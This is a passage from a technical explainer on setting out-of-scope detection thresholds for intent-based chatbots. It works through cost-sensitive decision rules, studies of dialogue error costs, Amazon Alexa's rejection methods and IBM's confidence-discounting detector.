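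Others take the same side. Alok, Gupta and Ananthakrishnan (2022), in *Design Considerations for Hypothesis Rejection Modules in Spoken Language Understanding Systems*, discuss a user who asks Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for the time in Boston. If the system's best interpretation is a request to play music, they argue, a follow-up question or even silence is better than music. Tattle's *testing how to keep an LLM on topic* (2026) covers a reproductive-health chatbot in India and treats answers to unrelated health questions as the greater concern, because nobody tuned the chatbot for them. (Tattle calls such answers false positives.)

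There are equally serious reasons to tolerate misses. If most messages are in scope, even a small false-positive rate makes the system refuse many requests it could have met. A detector that refuses "what do I owe for water" will often refuse a rephrasing too, since the two sentences have similar embeddings. If the fallback then says that the assistant can't help with water bills, the user may believe it and never ask again. A miss can often still be caught. If the assistant asks "transfer 100 dollars to checking?" before it moves any money, the customer can say no, and the miss adds only one extra turn.

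Work on neighbouring problems supports parts of this argument. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts which queries a clinical language-model system will answer badly. It favours precision when a flag withholds the answer, and its strictest setting reached 88% precision with three false positives in the whole test set. If the flag only adds a warning or an extra check, it accepts many more false positives to get nearly complete recall. *TRACER* (2026), which covers predicting dialogue failure, recommends a conservative threshold where interrupting the user is disruptive. Its chosen threshold caught 54% of failing dialogues at a false-positive rate of 14%. Businesses also have a reason to avoid false alarms, since they often judge a chatbot by how few conversations it passes to a person. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) considers in-scope performance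 the best offline predictor of that figure.

The two preferences rest on different assumptions about the traffic, the fallback and the harm a wrong action does. A developer who quantifies these can calculate which preference to follow.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a particular query is OOD, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Accepting the query has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

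(1 − p) C_FP < p C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any choice between two classes. If both errors are equally bad, the system should flag a query once it is more likely OOD than not. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off drops to 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%, so the system should refuse some queries that it probably supports. Similarly, Elkan notes that a bank can be right to decline a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

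Each cost is the cost of the error minus the cost of the correct decision. An unsupported request goes to the fallback even when the detector works, so C_FN is the cost of a wrong answer minus the cost of the fallback. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $12 in complaints and repairs, the fallback is a conversation with a person that costs $5, and serving a supported query costs nothing. Then C_FN is $7, C_FP is $5, and the cut-off is 5/12, or 42%. Using $12 for C_FN would lower the cut-off to 29% and send too many customers to the staff. Elkan found the same kind of mistake in a well-known credit dataset. Its cost table assigns a cost to turning away a good customer but not to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

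The rule also needs a real probability, and neither a cosine distance nor a softmax confidence is one. Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically for classifiers that rank examples well but estimate probabilities badly. A developer can count the misses and false alarms at each threshold on a set of labelled queries, multiply each count by the cost of that error, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

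### How the share of OOD queries changes the answer

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 queries, of which 400 are OOD, and its detector has two possible settings. Setting A has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Setting B has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A produces 40 misses and 480 false alarms, and B produces 160 misses and 96 false alarms. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs f, A is cheaper when

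40m + 480f < 160m + 96f

or m > 3.2f. The precision of A is only 43%, so most of the people it refuses had a supported request. A is still the better setting if a miss is, say, five times as bad as a false alarm.

If 7,200 of the 10,000 queries are instead OOD, as could happen when a new assistant supports few of the things its users want, A produces 720 misses and 140 false alarms, while B produces 2,880 misses and 28 false alarms. A is the better choice when a miss does more than 112 / 2,160, or about 0.05, times as much harm as a false alarm. The table also includes the two extremes of accepting every query and refusing every query.

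| OOD queries | Setting | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Cheapest if a miss costs this many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Accept everything | 400 | 0 | – | Under 0.4 |
| 400 | B | 160 | 96 | 71% | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| 400 | A | 40 | 480 | 43% | 3.2 to 228 |
| 400 | Refuse everything | 0 | 9,600 | 4% | Over 228 |
| 7,200 | Accept everything | 7,200 | 0 | – | Under 0.0065 |
| 7,200 | B | 2,880 | 28 | 99% | 0.0065 to 0.05 |
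| 7,200 | A | 720 | 140 | 98% | 0.05 to 3.7 |
| 7,200 | Refuse everything | 0 | 2,800 | 72% | Over 3.7 |

A developer who thinks misses are mostly harmless should switch the detector off if there are only 400 OOD queries. If there are 7,200, a developer who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm should send every query to the fallback until the assistant supports more intents.

The point at which A overtakes B drops by a factor of about 62, the same factor by which the ratio of OOD to in-scope queries rises (from 1 : 24 to 2.57 : 1). This happens because, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) explain, prevalence and cost affect the best classifier only through their product for each class. Making OOD queries 62 times as common relative to in-scope ones therefore has the same effect as making each miss 62 times as costly.

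A threshold chosen on a benchmark therefore carries the benchmark's mix of queries with it. Elkan proves how to correct a probability for a new mix, and the result is simplest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new OOD : in-scope ratio) / (old OOD : in-scope ratio)

If a query has a 50% chance of being OOD at the proportions of CLINC150's test set, it has a 16% chance when OOD queries make up 4% of traffic and a 92% chance when they make up 72%. The adjusted figures assume that only the proportions change. If real users also ask for different things than the benchmark's crowd workers did, the original probability was already wrong.

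### Measuring what errors cost

Many developers guess the costs. One rule of thumb sets the cost of a misunderstanding at twice that of a needless rejection, because the user needs at least one more turn to correct it. In *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus (2007) instead estimated the costs from recorded dialogues. The errors came from speech recognition, not OOD queries, but the system likewise had to choose between acting on an uncertain interpretation and rejecting it.

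His data came from RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms. Forty-six people held 449 dialogues with it, and the system rejected any utterance with a confidence below 0.3. For each dialogue, Bohus counted how many details per turn, such as a date or room size, the system accepted correctly and incorrectly. He then fitted a model that predicts from these counts whether the booking succeeds. He did this separately for three kinds of question. The middle columns give the change in the log-odds of success for each extra detail per turn.

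| What the system had asked | Correct detail | Incorrect detail | Best confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open question ("How may I help you?") | +0.58 | −0.37 | 0 |
| A yes-or-no question | +3.39 | −0.62 | 0 |
| A specific detail, such as a start time | +2.53 | −3.56 | 0.61 |

A threshold of 0 means the system should never reject an utterance. After an open question, the old threshold had wrongly rejected 17.4% of utterances, compared with 2% or less elsewhere. An error that early in the dialogue did little damage. After a request for a specific detail, a wrong value could ruin the booking, so the system should be stricter than before. Bohus projected that the new thresholds would raise the success rate from 82.75% to 87.16%, but did not test this with new users.

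This result comes closest to empirical support for tolerating misses, but it depends heavily on who was calling. The participants were assigned tasks that RoomLine could perform. Callers to an earlier version had often explored its limits with long, unsupported requests, so the confidence model trained on those calls had learned to assign low confidence to long utterances. Never rejecting was therefore best for traffic with few unsupported requests, much as the cost rule implies, but it might well have been wrong for the earlier callers. The estimate of −0.37 is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.47.

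How much each error matters also differs between systems. In the earlier study *Modeling the cost of misunderstanding errors in the CMU Communicator dialog system*, Bohus and Alexander Rudnicky found that the two kinds of error traded off equally over a wide range of thresholds, so the exact threshold probably mattered little in that system.

Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, measured the cost of errors in syllables. The data came from 16 people using a spoken navigation system in a virtual city. The total number of syllables spoken was the best predictor of user satisfaction. If the system misunderstood the user's destination, the dialogue grew by an average of 261.6 syllables. If it rejected a correct detail, getting an equivalent one took 15.0 syllables. By the cost rule, the system should reject a destination once the chance that it is wrong exceeds 15 / (15 + 261.6), or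 5.4%.

But a system can also ask "An ATM?" and wait for an answer. By Skantze's estimates, this adds about 9 syllables to the dialogue on average if the interpretation is right, partly because a third of users failed to confirm a correct one, and about 5 if it is wrong. Asking adds the fewest syllables on average when the chance of an error is between 3.5% and 53%. The system should accept the interpretation below that range and reject it above. For a detail that matters less, such as the number of storeys of a building the user can see, asking was never the option that added the fewest syllables.

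These results support the idea that a confirmation can catch a miss, but only if the system waits for a reply. Skantze's system sometimes repeated what it had heard and moved on ("OK, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?"). When it had misheard, users failed to correct it 82% of the time. Skantze suspects that the system's intonation contributed and that users didn't recognise what the repeated phrases were for.

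A bot that can ask the user a question needs more than one threshold. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, distinguishes two in its guide *set bot confidence thresholds*: a confirmation threshold, below which the bot asks the user to confirm its best guess, and a rejection threshold. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, also use two thresholds but send the uncertain cases between them to human reviewers.

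### Amazon Alexa's limit on misses

Developers who can't put a price on each error can instead fix the highest rate of misses they will tolerate. Kim and Kim (2018), in *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting*, did this for Alexa. Their classifier assigns an utterance to a domain, which is a group of related intents such as weather, or to an OOD class. OOD utterances include requests that Alexa can't act on, badly misheard speech and remarks like "Oh no nothing". Kim and Kim regard false rejections as relatively less important than misses, and state the goal as

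maximise accuracy, subject to miss rate ≤ T

The miss rate is 1 minus OOD recall, so a T of 5% requires a recall of at least 95%.

A neural network can't optimise this directly, because the miss rate is a count that jumps when a single utterance changes class. Kim and Kim therefore adjust how much each kind of utterance contributes to training. One network reads the utterance and feeds both the domain classifier and a separate yes-or-no OOD detector, whose losses add up to a joint loss for each utterance. The total is

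loss = (2 − λ) × (joint loss on in-scope utterances) + λ × (joint loss on OOD utterances)

Training begins with λ at 1, so errors on in-scope and OOD utterances count equally. After each pass through the training data, the algorithm measures the miss rate on separate development data. It raises λ by a step of 0.1 if the rate is above T and lowers it by the same step otherwise. If the first check fails, for example, the weights become 0.9 and 1.1, so an error on an OOD utterance counts about 22% more than one on an in-scope utterance. The step halves each time the rate falls from above T to T or below, so λ settles near the smallest value that meets the limit. The rest of training can then improve accuracy.

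Kim and Kim tested the method on real Alexa utterances with two sets of labels: 21 domains built by Amazon and 1,500 "skills" built by outside developers. The table gives accuracy at different limits on the miss rate. For the shared networks, it shows the best result over several weights for the yes-or-no detector, though the choice of weight made little difference.

| Model | 21 domains, limit 6% | 21 domains, limit 5% | 1,500 skills, limit 2% | 1,500 skills, limit 1% |
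|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector and classifier | 85.7% | 83.7% | 77.5% | 72.4% |
| Shared network, threshold only | 89.3% | 88.4% | 78.4% | 74.3% |
| Shared network with reweighting | 90.7% | 90.4% | 79.3% | 77.3% |

With no limit, the shared network was 91.1% accurate and missed 9.75% of OOD utterances on the 21 domains. Roughly halving the misses lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with reweighting and by 2.6 points with a threshold alone. The advantage of reweighting grows as the limit gets stricter.

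Cutting the miss rate from 9.75% to 5% avoids about 1,000 misses on the 21-domain test, which has about 112,000 in-scope and 21,000 OOD utterances. If accuracy covers the whole test set, as the stated goal implies, the 0.7-point drop in accuracy means about 900 more errors in total. Since there are about 1,000 fewer misses, in-scope errors must rise by about 1,900. The 5% limit is therefore worthwhile if a miss is at least 1.9 times as bad as an in-scope error. With a threshold alone, a miss would have to be about 4.5 times as bad.

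Elkan would have expected reweighting to help less, because he argues that changing the balance of training examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers. He recommends training on the data as it is and adjusting the decision afterwards. Neural networks may differ, since the weights change what the shared layers learn. But the threshold in Kim and Kim's comparison was also a weak baseline. It labelled an utterance OOD when the highest confidence was low, which also rejects utterances whose probability is split between two supported domains. A threshold on the probability of the OOD class itself would be closer to Elkan's rule, but their comparison doesn't include one.

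The tests were also more favourable than deployment in one respect. A model that meets the limit on development data can exceed it on new data, so Kim and Kim adjusted every model's threshold to match the target on the test set. This makes the comparison fair, but developers of a live system don't have the labels to do it.

A fixed limit is easy to explain and check, but it doesn't account for how common OOD queries are. A recall of 95% may be far too high a target for an assistant that receives few OOD queries and too low for one that receives almost only OOD queries.

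### Where Alexa's rejection modules sit

Alok and colleagues put the decision to reject in a separate model that runs after Alexa has interpreted the utterance. Each domain scores its own interpretations, such as "play the song Moana" from music and "read the book Moana" from books, and the system ranks them. A rejection module can check each domain's best interpretation before the ranking, or a single module can check the top-ranked interpretation afterward.

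In both designs, the module is a small neural network that takes as input the utterance, the proposed interpretation and the system's confidence in it. Alok and colleagues trained the modules on about 720,000 utterances held out from the main system's training and tested them on about 100,000 more. For training, they labelled an interpretation "accept" if it matched the human annotation and "reject" otherwise. They count any wrong interpretation that the module accepts as a false accept, including a misread in-scope request, and give both rates as shares of all test utterances, so their figures are not comparable with Kim and Kim's.

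| Rejection module | Information used | Wrong interpretations accepted | Correct interpretations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9% | 0% |
| One per domain | Confidence only | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| One per domain | Confidence, utterance and interpretation | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| One for the whole system | Confidence only | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| One for the whole system | Confidence, utterance and interpretation | 4.6% | 2.5% |

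The extra information matters more than the position of the module. With confidence alone, the per-domain modules stop 6.0 wrong interpretations per hundred utterances and block 5.0 correct ones, so they are worthwhile only if a wrong response is at least 0.83 times as bad as a needless rejection. With all the information, they stop 6.4 and block 2.5, which lowers that figure to 0.39. A module that receives the utterance can learn which kinds of request normally get low scores, and a single confidence threshold cannot account for this.

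Since the two designs perform equally well, the choice depends on how a company organises its work. With one module per domain, each team can retrain its own module and choose its own balance of errors, but the company has to maintain a module for every domain. A single module is easier to maintain, but it needs retraining whenever any domain changes, because any change can alter which interpretation ranks highest. In the per-domain design, if the music module wrongly accepts an interpretation, a better one from the books domain can still outrank it. In either design, a correct interpretation is lost if a module rejects it.

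In a second experiment, on automatic transcripts, Alok and colleagues gave the per-domain modules information from the speech recogniser, such as its confidence in the words. Accepted errors fell from 4.2% to 3.8% and wrongful rejections from 2.3% to 1.9%, whereas moving a threshold can't reduce both at once.

False alarms can also be hard to count, because a user whom the system refuses may leave without complaining, while a wrong action tends to provoke a complaint. Chada, Natarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Error Detection in Large-Scale Natural Language Understanding Systems Using Transformer Models*, studied a related problem at Alexa, which was sending requests meant for one small domain, with under 0.5% of the traffic, to other domains. RoBERTa was too slow for live use, so they ran it over past traffic to find likely errors for human annotators to check. At best the model had a precision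 of 37.4% and a recall of 28.3%, which would be unacceptable in a detector that refuses users. Here a false alarm took only an annotator's time, and the annotators found real errors five times as fast as before. Training the live system on those examples cut such errors by about 20%.

### A threshold for each intent

A miss that ends in a money transfer does more harm than one that ends in a joke, so a single threshold can't suit both. Suppose a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm when the best-matching intent is "transfer money", but only half as much when it is "tell a joke". By the cost rule, the system should refuse a supposed transfer request when the chance that it is OOD exceeds 5%, and a supposed joke request only when that chance exceeds 67%.

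The classifier also tends to be more confident about some intents than others. *Revisit Overconfidence for OOD Detection* (Wu, He et al., 2022) gives two examples from CLINC150. "Can you call me a different name" is in-scope, but three intents concern names, so the classifier has low confidence and a global threshold rejects the request. "Please clean the car windows" is OOD, but it resembles smart-home requests such as "please lock the doors", so the classifier has high confidence and the request is accepted. A lower confidence threshold for the naming intents and a higher one for the smart-home intents would fix both errors.

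Wu and colleagues group the validation queries, both in-scope and OOD, by the classifier's top-ranked intent. For each group they pick the threshold with the best OOD F1, or keep the global threshold if the group has no OOD queries. On CLINC150's own OOD queries, these thresholds raised the OOD F1 of softmax confidence from 54.7% to 64.4%. Their strongest detector in the same comparison, which used better-trained embeddings and a score based on all the raw outputs, gained only one point, from 74.3% to 75.3%.

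The softmax detector's errors changed as follows.

| Error | Global threshold | Threshold per intent |
|---|---|---|
| OOD query accepted | 576 | 378 |
| In-scope query refused | 156 | 284 |
| In-scope query given the wrong intent | 290 | 234 |
| Total | 1,022 | 896 |

The change results in 198 fewer misses and 128 more refusals. In-scope errors rise by only 72, because some of the refused queries would have got the wrong intent anyway. The change is worthwhile if a miss is at least 0.36 times as bad as an in-scope error.

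The thresholds may not have needed to differ between intents to achieve this. The new thresholds reject more queries overall, and a stricter global threshold would also have reduced misses. The global threshold was the one that maximised F1 on CLINC150's validation set, where the small share of OOD queries favours thresholds too lenient for the test set. A group with one OOD query and about 20 in-scope ones has a higher share of OOD queries, so part of the gain may come from this higher share. A fairer comparison would measure both methods' recall at the same false-positive rate.

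With 100 OOD validation queries for 150 intents, at least 50 intents keep the global threshold, and many of the others depend on a single example. The method still held up better than a global threshold when Wu and colleagues cut the OOD validation queries to 20. For a detector with ordinary training, OOD F1 dropped by 13.4 points with the method and by 22.8 with a global threshold. Neither version accounts for the cost of errors, but a developer could choose the threshold in each group to minimize total cost instead of maximizing F1.

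### Setting a threshold without OOD examples

Wu and colleagues point out that many detectors described as unsupervised still need labelled OOD queries to set the threshold. Developers of a new assistant may have none, but they can still control the false-positive rate, because it depends only on in-scope queries. They score in-scope queries that the detector hasn't trained on, decide what share they are willing to refuse, and set the threshold so that the detector refuses that share. With 3,000 such queries and a false-positive rate of 5%, they would set the threshold at the 150th highest OOD score.

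The estimated rate is more reliable when it is based on more queries. If the true rate is 5%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points with 3,000 queries and 2.2 with 100. Most teams have too little data to set a separate threshold for each intent, since with 20 validation queries per intent, a single query changes the estimate by 5 percentage points.

This procedure gives no information about recall, but live traffic then provides some about prevalence. If the detector refuses 5% of in-scope queries and flags a share F of all messages, at least

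(F − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05)

of the messages must be OOD. Setting A in the earlier example flags 840 of the 10,000 queries when 400 are OOD, which gives a lower bound of 3.6%, close to the true 4%. When 7,200 are OOD, it flags 6,620, and the bound is 64%. A developer can therefore tell which half of the cost table applies before labelling a single OOD query, provided that real in-scope messages resemble the validation queries.

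Estimating recall requires a stand-in for real out-of-distribution queries. Rashwan and colleagues tuned DROID with open-domain questions, which are easy to collect but very different from most supported intents. Researchers can also hide some of the supported intents, as they do with CLINC150. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tests this approach with models that choose from a list of options supplied with each request. Removing the correct option from the list turns any labelled query into one that the model should reject.

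On CLINC150, with five options per query, all three models in the study rejected queries whose correct intent had been hidden less often than the dataset's own OOD queries. Jev rejected 64% of the hidden-intent queries and 77% of the OOD queries, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B rejected 45% and 67%. The remaining options were the closest wrong intents, so the hidden-intent queries were probably closer to the supported intents than the OOD queries were. Recall on hidden intents may therefore underestimate recall on ordinary OOD queries and be a more realistic estimate for near-OOD queries.

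Copying a threshold from another system is much riskier. The same study chose thresholds on one classification task, allowing at most 5% false rejections, and applied them to others, such as sorting news articles by topic or naming the emotion in a text. For each of the two models tested, 6 of the 12 transfers exceeded the 5% limit. Jev's threshold from encyclopedia entries rejected 69% of the answerable emotion texts, while its threshold from the emotion task rejected nothing on any task. With a threshold set using 80 labelled pairs from the news task itself, Jev caught 82.5% of the unanswerable cases at a false-rejection rate of 3.3%. These tasks differ more than two banking assistants would. But even a threshold set on the right task sometimes exceeded the limit on new texts, so a developer should keep measuring false rejections after launch.

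## IBM's assistant platform and graded confidence

IBM's assistant platform had more than 10,000 customers when Cheng Qian and colleagues described its detector in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*. They report that only a small fraction of chatbot designers try to change the default threshold. Most designers aren't machine learning experts. They tend to supply many more examples for some intents than for others, and often no OOD examples at all. IBM therefore needed one detector whose default settings work tolerably well for everyone.

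### Containment rate

Businesses usually judge these chatbots by containment rate, which is the share of conversations that the chatbot does not hand over to a person for quality reasons. A chatbot that hands over 125 of 1,000 conversations because it can't help has a containment rate of 87.5%. Developers can't measure this before launch, so they need a substitute, and Qian and colleagues consider in-scope performance the best one.

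They give no figures to support this, but it is plausible. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 conversations are in-scope, 100 are OOD, and the chatbot hands over every query it flags. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, it hands over 80 + 45 = 125 conversations, so containment is 87.5%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 3% raises containment to 89.3%. Raising recall to 90% instead lowers containment to 86.5%, although ten more customers reach someone who can help. A customer who gives up after a wrong answer also counts as contained, since no handover took place.

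According to Qian and colleagues, businesses want containment, but they also want the assistant to hand over quickly when a request is unsupported, which is a reason not to switch the detector off. Qian and colleagues also note that needless handovers add to the staff's work and make the chatbot less valuable. An assistant can avoid some handovers by listing several likely intents and asking which one the customer meant, but if the request is unsupported, none of the options will be right.

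### Turning a distance into a discount

The platform's intent classifier gives each intent a confidence score. Intents often overlap in business chatbots, so a supported query that fits two of them can get a low score, as it can with softmax confidence. A separate yes-or-no detector avoids this problem, but it can override the classifier's choice even when that choice has a score close to the maximum. IBM's detector instead lowers the classifier's confidence according to how unfamiliar the query is.

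During training, the system computes an embedding x for each in-scope example and mixes it with the average embedding μ of its intent:

v = w x + (1 − w) μ

It stores v in an index for nearest-neighbour search. Qian and colleagues don't publish the weights or explain the mixing, but it probably reduces the harm from a single bad example. Suppose the average embedding for "lost card" is (1, 0), and someone wrongly adds "I lost my report card", which has the embedding (0, 1). With equal weights, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.5). A new question about report cards at (0, 1) then has a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.29 from the stored vector, whereas it would be 0 without the mixing. The drawback is that unusual but genuine phrasings also end up further from their stored examples.

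If the designer has supplied OOD examples, the system stores their embeddings in the same index, unmixed. When a query arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbour in the index and takes the cosine distance d. If that neighbour is an OOD example, it adds a constant to d. It then calculates

final confidence = (1 − f(d)) × classifier confidence

where

f(d) = d, if d is 0.5 or more

f(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(d − 0.5))), if d is below 0.5

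The lower part of the formula is an S-shaped curve that keeps the discount small for queries close to a training example. The constant a sets the curve's steepness, and developers can tune it for each application. With a = 10, a query with a classifier confidence of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2 gets a discount of about 5%, which leaves 0.76. A discount equal to the distance would have left 0.64. A query with the same confidence but a distance of 0.85 gets an 85% discount, which leaves 0.12. The platform's default threshold is 0.2, so the assistant accepts the first query and treats the second as OOD. If a were 4 or below, the curve would discount close matches by more than the distance itself.

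The next table shows the final confidence for other combinations, again with a = 10.

| Classifier confidence | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.4 | Distance 0.6 | Distance 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The system therefore tolerates more distance when the classifier is more confident. It rejects a query with a confidence of 0.8 only beyond a distance of 0.75, but one with a confidence of 0.25 beyond about 0.36. The result is still a graded score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, so a designer can have the assistant ask a clarifying question at 0.32 and act immediately at 0.76.

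The constant for OOD neighbours lets designers correct particular mistakes. If a query is 0.3 away from a known OOD example and the classifier's confidence is 0.8, the distance alone leaves 0.70. If the constant is 0.5, the distance becomes 0.8 and the final confidence drops to 0.16, so the system rejects the query.

### Results on the benchmark collection

Qian and colleagues compared four ways of rejecting queries on 13 test sets from eight public datasets, including CLINC150, BANKING77 and HINT3. They used IBM's production classifier and detector throughout, so the comparison is between ways of combining the two. The table gives averages over all test sets. The last column is the out-of-scope recall when the system accepts 95% of in-scope queries. This equals 100% minus the published FPR@95, because the study treats in-scope as the positive class.

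| Method | In-scope accuracy | OOD recall | OOD F1 | OOD recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra OOD class | 90.4% | 64.8% | 74.1% | – |
| Highest intent confidence | 85.9% | 65.2% | 70.0% | 55.6% |
| Yes-or-no detector | 86.9% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 69.7% |
| Discounting | 86.4% | 79.3% | 80.6% | 72.8% |

At the same false-positive rate, discounting detects 17 percentage points more OOD queries than confidence alone, but only three points more than the yes-or-no detector. So most of the improvement over confidence alone comes from using distance at all, and a smaller part comes from applying it gradually.

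The extra class has the best in-scope accuracy. Its weakness appears when near-OOD and far-OOD queries are tested separately.

| OOD queries in the test | Recall, extra class | Recall, discounting | In-scope accuracy, extra class | In-scope accuracy, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 92.8% | 80.8% | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| Far | 32.7% | 71.4% | 89.4% | 85.7% |
| Both | 64.8% | 79.3% | 90.4% | 86.4% |

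The extra class does so well on near-OOD queries because the classifier has trained on very similar ones. For datasets without OOD queries, Qian and colleagues relabelled some intents as OOD and used examples of those intents in both training and testing. In the StackOverflow dataset, for example, they relabelled questions about the programming language Python. The classifier trains on 1,800 of these questions, and the test set contains 2,000 more.

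The classifier's low recall on far-OOD queries shows that it overfits to these OOD examples. The full CLINC150 set was the only one with any far-OOD queries in its training data, and it had just 100. If an unfamiliar query doesn't resemble the OOD examples, a classifier with an extra class often assigns it to a supported intent. Discounting works better on such queries because a query far from every stored example gets a large discount even if no one has supplied a similar OOD example. Qian and colleagues are also wary of artificial OOD examples, which could introduce misleading patterns.

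Discounting does worse than the extra class on near-OOD queries, with recall 12 points lower and an F1 of 76.3% against 90.8%, although they describe the two as on par. If designers know which unsupported requests to expect and have plenty of labelled examples, an extra class is clearly better at catching those requests. The test provides much less evidence about near-OOD requests that nobody anticipated, because its near-OOD queries came from intents represented in training.

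The near and far rows are also not strictly comparable, because only eight of the 13 test sets contain far-OOD queries. The in-scope accuracy of discounting differs between the "near" and "both" rows, although the in-scope queries should be the same. The two rows probably used different thresholds, so there may be no single detector setting that achieves both 80.8% and 71.4%.

### What discounting costs supported users

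On the combined test, discounting has 3.9 points lower in-scope accuracy than the extra class but 14.5 points higher OOD recall. If 100 of 1,000 queries are OOD, discounting makes about 35 more in-scope errors and misses 14 or 15 fewer OOD queries. By the cost rule, it is the better choice if a miss is at least 2.4 times as bad as an in-scope error.

This is awkward for a company that uses in-scope performance to predict containment, because in-scope accuracy favours the extra class. However, discounting has the higher average F1 on in-scope intents (79.7% against 72.8%), a measure that also penalises wrongly accepting OOD queries. Qian and colleagues don't say which measure predicts containment better, and they report no containment rates for any method.

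### Limits on time and memory

IBM's platform ran over 100,000 customer-specific models, and each chatbot served millions of queries a month. Designers work by trial and error, changing some examples and testing the result, so the detector must train in a minute or less. The spelling checker, entity recogniser, intent classifier and OOD detector must together process each customer message within 10 milliseconds.

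These limits favour a detector that stores embeddings. Adding an example to an index takes far less work than fine-tuning a language model for each customer, which several methods with higher benchmark scores require. In production, 99% of training runs finished within 30 seconds, and 99% of the OOD models were at most 70 megabytes. At the platform's maximum of 25,000 in-scope examples, 25,000 OOD examples and 2,000 intents, the model stayed below 150 megabytes. Qian and colleagues don't report how much of the 10 milliseconds the detector uses.

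They also tried the discounting method with an auto-encoder, using its reconstruction error as the OOD score. OOD F1 rose from 80.6% to 83.2%, and in-scope accuracy fell by about half a point. At a false-positive rate of 5%, discounting beat the yes-or-no detector by nine points of recall with the auto-encoder and by three with the distance-based score. They don't explain why the production system uses distance, but an auto-encoder would probably take more work to train for each customer.

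### Product names and other special terms

A company's product names may be missing from the sentence encoder's training text, so the detector can misclassify them as gibberish. On IBM's platform, designers can list such terms as entities, each with a set of synonyms. A "cell phone" entity might include "iphone 11", "iphone xr" and "galaxy".

One simple approach is to join all the synonyms into a single artificial in-scope example, so that a detector using individual words or short phrases will recognise them. Qian and colleagues say this works well in practice, but it ignores context. For example, "A galaxy is a huge collection of gas" contains the listed synonym "galaxy" but has nothing to do with phones.

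The platform also lets designers write training examples with a placeholder for the whole entity, called an entity proxy. The system should then give "i want an iphone 11" and "i want an iphone xr" the same intent and confidence. This saves designers from writing an example for every phone model, but the assistant behaves inconsistently if the system treats any synonym differently. Numbers are also ambiguous, since "11" may be a quantity in one message and part of "Windows 11" in another. The study doesn't measure how much either technique improves detection.

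### The test on live traffic

Before the new detector affected users, Qian and colleagues ran it for months on a random 10% of real traffic. For more than 85% of queries, the top intent's confidence differed by less than 10% from its confidence under the old detector.

They wanted small changes because customers build rules on these scores. A designer may have set the assistant to hand over below 0.3 and ask a follow-up question below 0.6. If a new detector shifted all the scores, those rules would trigger at the wrong times, even if the detector separated supported from unsupported queries better.

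The test therefore measured how disruptive the new detector would be, but not whether its decisions were correct. A detector identical to the old one would have scored perfectly. The test also couldn't measure customer satisfaction or containment, because users weren't yet getting the new results. Even a small change in confidence can alter a decision. If a query's confidence drops from 0.21 to 0.19, the assistant stops answering it. Up to 15% of queries changed by 10% or more.

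### Changes since then

According to release notes from IBM (2023), a new algorithm for detecting irrelevant input entered beta in June 2022 and became the recommended version in March 2023. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* appeared in December 2022, between those dates, so it probably describes this algorithm. In one example from the notes, a sample customer-service assistant was trained on "please suggest route from times square". The old version gave "please suggest route from central park" a low confidence and could reject it. The new version assigned it to the right intent with about 46% confidence, well above the default threshold.

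IBM still expected some customers to notice differences. In its documentation, IBM (2022) advised customers who ran the software on their own installations to test their assistants after an upgrade, and let them return to the previous version if they found a major problem. On its cloud service, IBM automatically retrained any model that hadn't been retrained for six months.

In May 2023, IBM began testing a new transformer-based language model for recognising intents in English, which it said needed less training data and handled typos better. Changing the model also changes the classifier confidence used in the discounting formula. That October, IBM (2023) extended the preview to languages including Arabic, Japanese and Italian. It also added a setting for how often the assistant decides that no action matches a request. When that happens, the assistant can search for an answer, switch topics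 or use a fallback.

Search has since become a more capable alternative to refusal. *Announcing new Gen AI capabilities to watsonx Assistant at Think 2024* (Morel, 2024) describes a feature that finds relevant passages in a company's documents and has a language model write an answer from them. The assistant may therefore be able to answer a query that matches no intent. For example, a bank's assistant with no intent for mortgage rules could answer a question about them if the bank has a document on the subject.

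IBM still offers the older approach in its platform, now called watsonx Assistant, which trains a customised model from each customer's data. IBM's *List counterexamples* documents how designers can mark inputs as irrelevant, and its *Building your AI assistant with actions* describes assistants that recognise requests from example phrases and can ask clarifying questions. None of this documentation gives the scoring formula, so it is unclear whether IBM still discounts confidence in the same way.

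IBM has mostly moved its development work away from assistants. In a discussion that Semage (2025) started on IBM's community site, Laurent de Clermont-Tonnerre, who appears to speak for the product team, called assistants "our legacy tech eventually meant to be retired". He said the assistant builder would stay as it was for the foreseeable future, but recommended starting new projects with agents, in which a large language model runs the conversation by default.

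## Real-user data compared with CLINC150

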